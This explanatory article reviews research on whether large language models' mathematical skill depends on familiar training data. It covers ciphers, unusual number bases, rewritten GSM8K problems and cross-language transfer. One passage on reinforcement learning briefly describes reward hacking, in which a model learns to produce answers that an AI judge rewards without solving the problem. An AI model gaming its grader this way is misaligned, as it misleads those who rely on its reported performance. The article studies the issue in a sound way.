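# Does the mathematical reasoning of large language models depend on their training data, and does it transfer to unfamiliar domains?

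## What does it mean to say that a model's mathematics depends on its training data?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model learns mathematics in training, not from rules of algebra written in by programmers, and the companies behind the strongest models mostly do not disclose what that training contains.

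Language models often do better on mathematics that resembles their training data. Some researchers conclude that the skill transfers poorly to new areas. Others answer that the unfamiliar problems are simply harder, or that the gap shrinks as models improve.

Language models have improved quickly at mathematics. In 2021 they still struggled with GSM8K, a set of school word problems that people found fairly simple, according to *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026). Four years later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which about 8% of human contestants manage, according to *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026). Smaller models also improved sharply. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model OLMo 2 scored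 0.9% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, while its successor Olmo 3.1, of the same size, scored 78.1%. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. It also reports that the community around the proof-checking program Lean certified the proof the next day. A finding about a model from 2023 therefore needs to be repeated on recent models before it counts as evidence about today's models.

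### How a model acquires mathematics

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge corpus. Given the words "the derivative of x² is", a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "2x", because many textbooks and web pages continue that way. The scale of training is unusually clear for the Olmo 3 models, because the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of their development. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

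Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of chosen examples. One example might pair the question "What is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30?" with a worked solution: 84 leaves 24 when divided by 30, 30 leaves 6 when divided by 24, and 6 divides 24, so the answer is 6. These sets can still be large. The public collection Open Math Reasoning has about 3.2 million question-answer pairs, and according to Hassid and colleagues, the largest fine-tuning sets contain hundreds of billions of tokens.

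In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model tries problems and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts its answer. For example, if the model makes many attempts to count the primes below 50, every attempt that ends in 15 is rewarded, whatever the reasoning behind it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains that the model must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule can verify it. Mathematics suits this method because the rule is reliable. Using a second language model as the judge leaves more room for reward hacking, in which the trained model learns to produce answers that the judge rewards but that don't solve the problem, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025).

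Most models now write a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that come before the answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a chain of thought that doesn't match the final answer. Two daughters plant some flowers, 20 more grow, 10 die, and the harvest fills 5 baskets with 4 flowers each. How many did each daughter plant? The model multiplies 5 by 4 to get 20, sets up x + 20 − 10 = 20, finds x = 10, and divides by two to get 5, but then gives 6 as its final answer. A score that counts only final answers can therefore understate what a model is able to do, since it gives no credit for correct steps. It can also overstate a model's ability when bad steps happen to lead to the right answer.

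Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a model's choice among solutions it could already produce or combines old skills into new ones, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They tested this on chess, where they controlled every game the models learned from, and found some evidence for both views. On easy puzzles, the training strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, though it also reinforced some wrong ones. Their largest model was tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems. Reinforcement learning also makes "training data" harder to define, because at this stage a model learns partly from its own successful attempts as well as from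 what people wrote.

### What counts as unfamiliar

A model's training distribution is the kinds of text and problems it learned from and how often each appeared. A problem's familiarity is how much of that material resembles it in wording, topic or method. Researchers cannot measure familiarity directly when the training data are secret.

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data. A contaminated model may simply repeat an answer from that data. Ettinger and colleagues also note that if earlier training already included the test, reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards can raise the score as much as reinforcement learning with correct rewards.

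A problem is out of distribution when it is unlike the training data in some stated respect, such as topic, length, format or method. The stated respect matters a great deal, as one counting problem can show. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, a set of matched training and test problems, ask how many different five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, where any string of letters counts as a word. The natural method is to split the count by the number of c's. Three c's give 40 words, two give 60 and one gives 30, which makes 130. A model that has learned this problem could meet any of the following:

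- New numbers. The supply is now four c's, two a's and one t. The same method gives 70.
- New wording. A ship carries three red flags, two white and two blue, and the crew signals by hoisting five in a row. How many signals are there? The answer is 130 again.
- A new topic. What is the fifth derivative, at x = 0, of (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6)(1 + x + x²/2)²? This looks like calculus, but multiplying out the brackets leads to exactly the same cases and the same 130.
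- A new method. There are n − 1 copies of each of three letters, and the word has n letters. Listing cases is now hopeless for large n. It is quicker to count all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the 3 that would need n copies of a single letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.
- Greater length. The supply is thirty letters of eight kinds, and the word has fifteen. The old method still works in principle, but there are thousands of cases and one slip spoils the total.

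Sun and colleagues test the model on the new-method version, which they pair with the original problem. They distinguish this test from two milder departures. In the first, the test is a larger case of a known problem. For example, the model learns to count rectangles in an octagon and must then count them in a twelve-sided figure. In the second, the test combines skills that the model practiced separately, such as finding common divisors of integers and finding roots of polynomials.

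Other researchers use "out of distribution" far more loosely or far more strictly, so the term covers very different tests. The training set in *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) consists of two collections of mathematical word problems. Four of its five "out-of-distribution" tests are other collections of mathematical problems, and the fifth is a held-out part of one of the training collections. Success on these tests shows that a model can handle new numbers and wording, and perhaps a new format. Zeng and colleagues used a much stricter test. They trained small models on single-digit sums from which they had removed zero as a number, then tested them on sums that contained it. The models failed without further examples, although they succeeded when the researchers withheld other digits in a similar way, so the rarity of a symbol evidently does not fully explain the failure.

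### The thesis, taken apart

Taken literally, the statement that a model's mathematics depends on its training data is trivial, since a student's mathematics also depends on what the student has learned. Nobody can differentiate a function without first learning what a derivative is or working it out from something else they have learned.

An experiment by Hassid and colleagues shows how strong this plain kind of dependence can be. They skipped pretraining on ordinary text and trained models from scratch on worked solutions alone. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) got 43% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Models with full pretraining still did better, by 8 to 20 points across the tests. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the makers of the training set had removed questions that closely resembled the test problems.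 Hassid and colleagues conclude that current training works largely by fitting models to the kinds of problem they will later be tested on. That is a fair reading of where the skill came from, but the model did solve problems it had not seen, and the experiment doesn't show how different a problem can be before the model fails.

The dispute is about how far a model's abilities extend beyond its training examples. Children also learn numbers from examples. As Zeng and colleagues recount, many children learn the meanings of "one" to "four" one at a time and then grasp how counting works, after which they can handle larger numbers without separate lessons. Their knowledge depends on their examples but extends well beyond them. Inventing a concept that is missing from everything one has learned is much harder, and people seldom do it quickly. For example, more than 2,400 years passed between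 the Babylonian placeholder for an empty position and a formal definition of zero as a number in 628. A model's inability to invent such a concept unaided therefore doesn't make it worse than a mathematician.

The serious version of the thesis bundles together three claims, and each can be true or false without the others.

(1) Accuracy rises with familiarity. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, note that a system trained to predict likely text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. For example, counting 29 letters takes the same procedure as counting 30, but GPT-4, a model from 2023, was far more accurate when the answer was 30, which probably appears more often in print. People similarly judge an argument valid more readily when they already agree with its conclusion,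 so a familiarity effect does not prove that a model lacks the underlying ability. Ku and colleagues borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does under a particular wording or test.

(2) Skill gained in one area transfers poorly to others. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. The areas may be branches of mathematics, such as algebra and topology, or broader domains, such as mathematics and programming. Developers train on many tasks at once partly because they hope for transfer. They expect, for instance, that practice at competitive programming in one language will help with other languages. Hassid and colleagues are pessimistic about transfer and hold that current training often fails on material that is rare in the training data or very different from it.

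(3) Poor transfer happens because the new area is unfamiliar. This causal claim is the hardest to establish. A model might instead fail because fine-tuning on the old area damaged an ability it had before, or because the new area requires longer calculations. It is also hard to trace a behavior to its source in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so Shen and colleagues used chess, where they could vary the data as they liked.

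A model's accuracy can depend on how familiar a problem is even if its skills transfer well between branches of mathematics. For example, it might do better on common problems than on rare ones in every branch, and still improve at geometry after practice in algebra. A model might also transfer poorly between two branches that its training data cover equally well, in which case lack of data is not the reason.

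The rival explanation is that unfamiliar problems are harder for any solver, human or machine. Problems that seldom appear in print are often long, advanced or awkward, so a low score on them may reflect their difficulty alone. Some experiments vary familiarity and difficulty together. For the larger-case tests in *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues trained models on problems below a threshold of complexity and tested them on problems above it, using a scale on which higher values were meant to require more reasoning. If accuracy falls above the threshold, this could be because the model was not trained on problems of that size, or because they have more steps where it can make a mistake. Separating the two causes requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on familiarity, such as the number of steps a solution needs.

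| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Accuracy rises with familiarity | When two versions of a task need the same steps, models do better on the commoner one | Equal accuracy on common and rare versions |
| (2) Skill carries over poorly | Training in one area leaves scores in other areas flat, or lowers them | Clear gains in areas that the added training left out |
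| (3) Unfamiliarity causes the poor transfer | Gaps between areas follow the amount of training material and close when researchers add more | Gaps that persist when the amount of material is equal |
| Rival: unfamiliar problems are harder | Gaps disappear among problems of equal difficulty, and people struggle with the same problems | A gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems that are equally hard |

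The rival account is compatible with a weak form of claim (1), since a gap can be due partly to difficulty and partly to familiarity. The question is how much of the gap remains after a fair comparison. Many common findings don't help answer it. For example, a fall in accuracy on longer problems fits both accounts equally well. Contamination also makes a gap look wider than the difference in skill, because it raises scores only on the familiar problems.

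## Do models do better on common versions of a task than on rare versions of the same task?

Researchers have tested whether models are more accurate on familiar problems by keeping the procedure the same and varying only how common the task, the question or the answer is in ordinary text. Rewriting a well-known test problem instead checks whether a model has memorized that particular question.

### Frequent numbers and arithmetic

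Early evidence came from models whose training data anyone could search. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text. They counted how often each whole number occurs in the Pile, then showed the model a few solved examples and asked it questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" They paired each number with the same numbers, from 1 to 50, so that they could compare the model's average score on that number with how often it occurs in the Pile.

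The model's accuracy closely followed how often the numbers occur. Razeghi and colleagues compared its accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers with its accuracy on the least common tenth. With two solved examples, the model got 36% of all multiplication questions right, and it scored 78 percentage points higher on the common numbers than on the rare ones. It got 88% of all addition questions right, with a gap of 17 points. Addition left less room for a gap because the model already answered most questions correctly. For converting decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end, the gap vanished with eight examples.

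Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, so all of them were in the model's training data. However, small and round numbers are both common in print and easy to multiply, which could also explain why the model did better on common numbers. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and they warn that other factors may be involved. GPT-J-6B was also a small model that answered without a chain of thought, so its scores are out of date.

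### Why a probable answer has an advantage

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used Bayes' rule to explain why probable answers should have an advantage. ("Autoregression" is another name for predicting the next word.) When a model trained to predict text receives a question, it should favor the output with the highest probability given that input. Bayes' rule splits this probability into parts:

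P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

The input is the same for every candidate answer, so only the numerator affects their ranking. The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well a candidate fits the question. The prior, P(output), measures how probable the candidate is as text, without the question.

If a task has only one right answer, the likelihood should be zero for every other answer, so the prior should make no difference. But a model learns from a limited number of examples, so its estimates are imperfect and some wrong answers keep a small likelihood. A high prior can then make one of them score higher than the right answer.

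In the cipher rot-13, for example, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Suppose a model must decode the last word of a sentence about people building a bridge of their own, or of an odd variant that ends in "owl" instead. The invented numbers below assume that the model gives the right reading of the cipher a likelihood of 0.9 and the wrong reading 0.01, and that "own" is a thousand times more probable than "owl" at the end of the sentence.

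| Coded word | Candidate | Likelihood | Prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bja | own (right) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| bja | owl | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| bjy | owl (right) | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.00045 |
| bjy | own | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The model handles the cipher equally well in both cases. It decodes "bja" correctly, but for "bjy" it prefers the wrong answer to "owl" by about 11 to 1. If it were better at the cipher, so that the likelihood of the wrong reading fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, it would prefer "owl" by 9 to 1. The prior would have no effect only if the likelihood of the wrong reading were zero.

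McCoy and colleagues argue that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it carried out this calculation, though they do not claim that a model does so internally. Relying on the prior is sensible for anyone who is unsure, such as a person reading a smudged letter.

The argument leads to three predictions. The journal version of the work, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), sets them out more fully. Models should do better when the right answer is probable text. They should also do better on common tasks, because more examples make the likelihoods more accurate. Probable questions should help less reliably, since a model that has learned a task can often perform it on new inputs.

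### Common and rare versions side by side

McCoy and colleagues tested the predictions on a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The table gives its accuracy on five pairs of tasks from the 2023 paper.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Letters moved 13 places | 51% | Letters moved 2 places | 2% |
| Apply a linear function | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
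| Form an acronym | First letter of each word | 76% | Second letter of each word | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Encode English in Pig Latin | Added ending "-ay" | 39% | Invented ending "-uv" | 13% |

The function (9/5)x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so many web pages show its inputs and outputs side by side. The function (7/5)x + 31 has no special use. In the main test, both functions received the same inputs, so the right answers differed. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the right answers matched. GPT-4 scored 44% on the Celsius function and still 0% on the other, a gap that the probability of the answers cannot explain.

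The shift ciphers allow a finer comparison, because there are 25 of them. In a large sample of web text, shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of 1 and 76% on a shift of 3, but below 3% on each of the 22 shifts other than 1, 3 and 13. Accuracy didn't match frequency exactly, since GPT-4 scored lower on a shift of 13 than on 1 or 3, although 13 was by far the most common. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's undisclosed training data may have a different mix of shifts from their sample.

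Number sorting served as a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so it was not generally worse at working backward.

McCoy and colleagues varied only the answer by using three sets of sentences: ordinary news sentences, the same sentences with unlikely words put in, and scrambled versions of these altered sentences. GPT-4 decoded rot-13 correctly 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% of the time when it was a scrambled one. For the same comparison, its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97% to 53%.

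The mistakes are stronger evidence for the Bayesian argument than the scores. McCoy and colleagues made ordinary sentences improbable by changing one word in each, then encoded them in rot-13. When GPT-4 decoded them, it produced the ordinary sentence more often than the altered one. For example, it decoded "their names were chanted for security reasons" as "their names were changed". The bridge and owl example comes from the same test, and GPT-4 did answer "own". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it sometimes produced famous lines, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. Difficulty alone would explain more errors, but not why the errors drift toward familiar text.

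In rot-13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters and moving a letter 13 places forward gives the same result as moving it 13 places back. But GPT-4 scored 51% when it had to produce English and 21% when it had to produce coded text.

The journal version extended the tests to five models and found exceptions. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, although it too did best around the common shift of 13. Llama 3 did only slightly better on the Celsius function than on the rare one, and that difference could have been due to chance. Some models had therefore learned more general procedures than others. The probability of the question had little or no effect on most tasks.

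### Addition in unusual bases

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made a similar comparison with two-digit addition. In everyday base-ten arithmetic, a column carries when it reaches ten, but in base nine it carries at nine. For 35 + 46 in base nine, the right column is 5 + 6, which is eleven, or one nine and two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. The left column is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 82, not 81 as in base ten.

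The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with a chain of thought, using a version from March 2023.

| Base | Two-digit sums | Four-digit sums | Two-digit sums after 16 solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 24.0% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 14.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 83.4% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 8.9% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 9.1% | 88.7% |

When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 which number comes next in each base, it answered correctly at least 90% of the time, so it had not simply ignored the instruction to change base.

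GPT-4 did far better in base 16 than in base nine on two-digit sums, even though base 16 has more sums of two single digits to learn (256, against 81). This is probably because programmers use base 16 and write about it. The advantage disappeared on four-digit sums, so how common a base is does not explain every difference in the table.

The last column shows that putting sixteen solved examples in the prompt closed the gap in base 8 and cut it to between 11 and 13 points in the other bases. The examples don't change the model's parameters, so GPT-4 already had much of the necessary ability but often failed to use it. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that one model can both reason and recite.

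### The same mathematics in other languages

Changing how a problem is written can also make it less like the training data. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply three-digit numbers, it was correct 46% of the time with the numbers written in digits and 17% of the time with them spelled out in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". Translation is a more useful test, because millions of people do mathematics in languages that are scarce in training data.

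Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, gave models the same problems in eleven languages and told them to answer in the language of the question. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 English problems. On a translated set of competition problems, it averaged 51.7% accuracy in the ten other languages, 27.5 points below its accuracy in English. In the languages with the least training text, it averaged 29.5%.

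Next they added Russian versions of the same 1,000 problems. The gap fell to 22.6 points and accuracy in the scarcest languages rose to 36.3%, while English accuracy hardly changed. The extra training data doesn't fully explain the improvement, because doubling the number of English problems instead gave an average of 55.8% across all eleven languages, against 57.9% for English plus Russian. Using the same problems in both languages also worked better than using different problems in each, which suggests that matching translations helped the model connect what it had learned in one language to another.

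Training in English alone carried over to other languages to some extent. The version of the model without instruction training improved from 12.0% to 22.5% on average across four tests in all eleven languages. Part of that gain may come from tidier formatting and answering in the requested language, which the training also rewarded, rather than from better reasoning.

Yang and colleagues also report a transfer index, which divides the relative gain in a new language by the relative gain in the training language. The index can be high even when the new language gains fewer points and remains far behind. For example, if English is the training language and rises from 40% to 50% while Swahili rises from 10% to 15%, the relative gains are 25% and 50%, so the index is 2. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the index as a supplement to plain accuracy.

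A performance gap between languages is weaker evidence about mathematics than a gap between two ciphers, because a model may know how to solve a problem and still misread it in Telugu. The experiment shows that familiar wording helps a model use the mathematics it knows, but it does not establish whether the model's errors come from misreading the problem or from poor reasoning.

### Are both versions equally hard for people?

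Neither McCoy and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested people on these pairs, so we have to judge whether the two versions are equally hard by comparing the steps each requires. By that measure, some pairs are much more closely matched than others.

Counting is the clearest case. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 was 97% accurate when counting 30 letters but only 17% accurate when counting 29. Anyone who counts to 30 one letter at a time passes 29 on the way, so 29 cannot be harder. Shift ciphers are also a good test, because a shift of 2 takes less counting by hand than a shift of 13, yet GPT-4 did far worse on the shift of 2. The two linear functions need the same multiplication, division and addition. Multiplying by 9/5 has a shortcut, doubling the number and subtracting a tenth of the result, but that hardly accounts for a score of zero on the other function.

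Other pairs differ more in difficulty. Most people would find reverse alphabetical order harder, since they learned the alphabet forward. Scrambled sentences are harder to remember than ordinary ones, and someone decoding a cipher can catch mistakes in an ordinary sentence by checking whether it makes sense. In base nine, people can't rely on the sums they know by heart. Wu and colleagues suspect that people could work in other bases if they had enough time, but concede that some bases may be harder than others and that there may be no objective measure of difficulty.

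These examples also complicate the rival explanation, because how hard people find a task depends partly on how familiar it is. People find reverse alphabetical order hard largely because they have practiced the other direction. If people and models struggle with the same version, the cause could still be that both lack practice. Item response theory, which estimates difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, has the same problem if every solver has had similar practice.

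People show some of the same effects. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers often took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle, and a study in which bilingual people solved mathematical problems better in the language they had practiced them in. They expect people to be less affected than models, because people can apply an explicit rule step by step. That was a reasonable guess when the comparison was with GPT-4, but newer models also work through long chains of steps.

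### How much remained in a reasoning model

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024.

o1's accuracy still depended heavily on how probable the answer was. In the cipher task, it ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. o1 decoded scrambled words almost as accurately as GPT-4 had decoded ordinary sentences. Its better reasoning raised both scores, but the gap between them was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

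The frequency of the task mattered much less. On the five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 scored about the same on both versions. It formed acronyms from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4. These results are evidence against the idea that models can only follow procedures that are common in print.

Scores near 100% can hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. In the sorting task, they gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", so it had to compare later letters. It then did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. In the cipher task, they used less probable sentences. o1 had done about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 on ordinary sentences, but it now did better with the more common shift of 13.

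The length of o1's chain of thought gave a second measure of difficulty. OpenAI hid the text of the chain from users but reported how many tokens it contained. Across the four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although it scored nearly the same on both. For sorting, linear functions and Pig Latin, the common and rare versions took about the same number of tokens. In some tasks, the model seems to have made up for unfamiliarity with longer reasoning.

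These results come from a model that is now two years old, and they don't reliably estimate the effect in 2026 models. Even if a newer model scored equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, that would not show that the effect had disappeared, because o1 had already reached the maximum score on several of them. A fair repeat would need harder versions or a count of the tokens used. It would also need to keep the model from running code, since a short program applies (7/5)x + 31 as reliably as it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it wrote and ran a program.

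## What happens when a well-known problem is rewritten?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with known answers. Publishing one risks contamination, meaning that the problems may end up in a model's training data. To test whether a model can do more than repeat stored answers, researchers write similar problems or alter the old ones, then compare the scores.

A fruit-picking problem from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) shows how different these alterations can be. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? The usual method is to add up the three days, which gives 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

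| Change | Altered problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Maria picks plums instead, in the same numbers | 190 |
| New numbers | Oliver picks 37 on Friday, 61 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday | 172 |
| An irrelevant clause | Five of the kiwis he picks on Sunday are smaller than average | 190 |
| An edit that defeats the usual method | On Sunday he picks a third of his total for all three days | 153 |

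In the last version, Sunday's number depends on the total, so adding up the days one by one no longer works and the problem needs an equation. If the total is T, then T = 44 + 58 + T/3, which gives T = 153.

A model may do worse on an altered problem for three reasons. It may have memorized the answer, and would still give 190 when the numbers change. It may have memorized a method and use it where it doesn't fit, for example by subtracting the five small kiwis because many word problems end in a subtraction. Or the altered problem may be harder for anyone, as the equation is for most schoolchildren. The original score is misleading if the model memorized the answers, but a memorized method is a real skill, even if it only works on some problems.

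### A fresh copy of GSM8K

The comparison is fairest when the new problems are as hard as the old ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, all written by people without help from language models. They matched the two sets by the number of solution steps and the size of the answer, then gave 14 people 15 minutes on each set. On average, these people solved 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new set was no harder.

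Some models lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new problems in GSM1k. Almost every version and size of Phi and Mistral did worse on them. The strongest models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, lost little or no accuracy. Even Phi-2, a small model that lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, which it could not have done by repeating stored answers.

To find out whether leaked test problems caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text that it saw in training. Models that assigned GSM8K a higher probability tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, even though it assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop, although their published training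 data contained a few GSM8K problems.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training problems that resemble the benchmark, or may have chosen the version of a model that scored best on it. Either practice would raise the GSM8K score without any leak. A leak may also make little difference to a model that can solve the problems anyway. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that the larger model had learned to do elementary mathematics.

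### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder sets by adding one or two clauses that the solver must use, such as a further discount on a phone call. In another set, they added a clause that was irrelevant to the solution. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of the 25 models they tested.

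| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | One useful clause added | Two useful clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

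New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was near the high end of the model's scores on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention contamination as one explanation, and they propose a broader one, that models copy the reasoning steps in their training data and cannot reason logically. The results with added useful clauses can't support the broader explanation, because those problems are longer and so harder for anyone. Moreover, GPT-4o and o1-mini scored almost as well when only the names and numbers changed.

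The smaller models did lose several points, but Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that many of these drops lie within sampling error. If a model's true accuracy is 88%, its score on 100 problems has a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or about 3.2 points, so chance alone would put the score between about 82% and 94% in 19 tests out of 20. Phi-3.5-mini's 82.1% on the new versions is just inside that range. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are too small for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred problems, so the true uncertainty may be larger still. The drops across so many models add little evidence that the effect is real, because the models all answered the same 100 original problems. If those happened to have convenient numbers, every model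 would have benefited.

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve every version of it in which only the names differ, and someone who doesn't should solve none. Gemma2-9b sometimes solved a problem but failed a renamed version of it. They admit that people also make such mistakes, but say this is very rare on arithmetic this easy. Their reply is a fair criticism of the model's reliability, but it is weak support for the claim about training data, because a careless solver who had never seen GSM8K would be inconsistent in the same way.

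Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. Their statistical model allows some templates to be harder than others, so it compares each original with its own variants. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats, which used reworded solved examples or asked for Python code. A non-significant result doesn't rule out a drop, particularly with only 100 originals, but these results show that the evidence for a general drop was much weaker than the original paper made it seem.

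New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. When they allowed for this, the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant in half of the remaining cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that the difference in arithmetic difficulty was too small to matter. They checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote down and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But small differences add up over several steps. If a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, those rates lead to scores of 95.7% and 93.4%. On those assumptions, arithmetic would account for about two of the eight points that the model lost.

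In *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to harder problems. Their benchmark, RV-Bench, has 115 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and 115 from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming. They rewrote the LeetCode problems as mathematics, expecting that models had not been trained on them in that form. A short program then produced five versions of each problem with random numbers.

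| Model | MATH originals | MATH, random numbers | MATH, all five versions right | LeetCode originals | LeetCode, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 92.5% | 85.2% | 80.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 57.4% | 61.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.4% | 46.4% | 25.2% | 33.0% | 27.1% |

Every model did worse with random numbers, including reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Hong and colleagues point to contamination as a likely cause. If it were the main cause, though, the drop should be larger on MATH than on the less familiar LeetCode problems, and for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 it was almost the same on both. (This is not decisive, since the original LeetCode examples are public too.)

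Less convenient numbers are another possible cause. In one MATH problem, a right triangle has short sides of 10 and 24, so the longest side is exactly 26 and the answer is 5/13. In one random version, the short sides are 16 and 10, so the longest side is √356 and the solver must round. Hong and colleagues adjusted the difficulty by hand and report no significant increase in calculation errors, but random numbers seldom work out as neatly as the ones people usually choose for competition problems.

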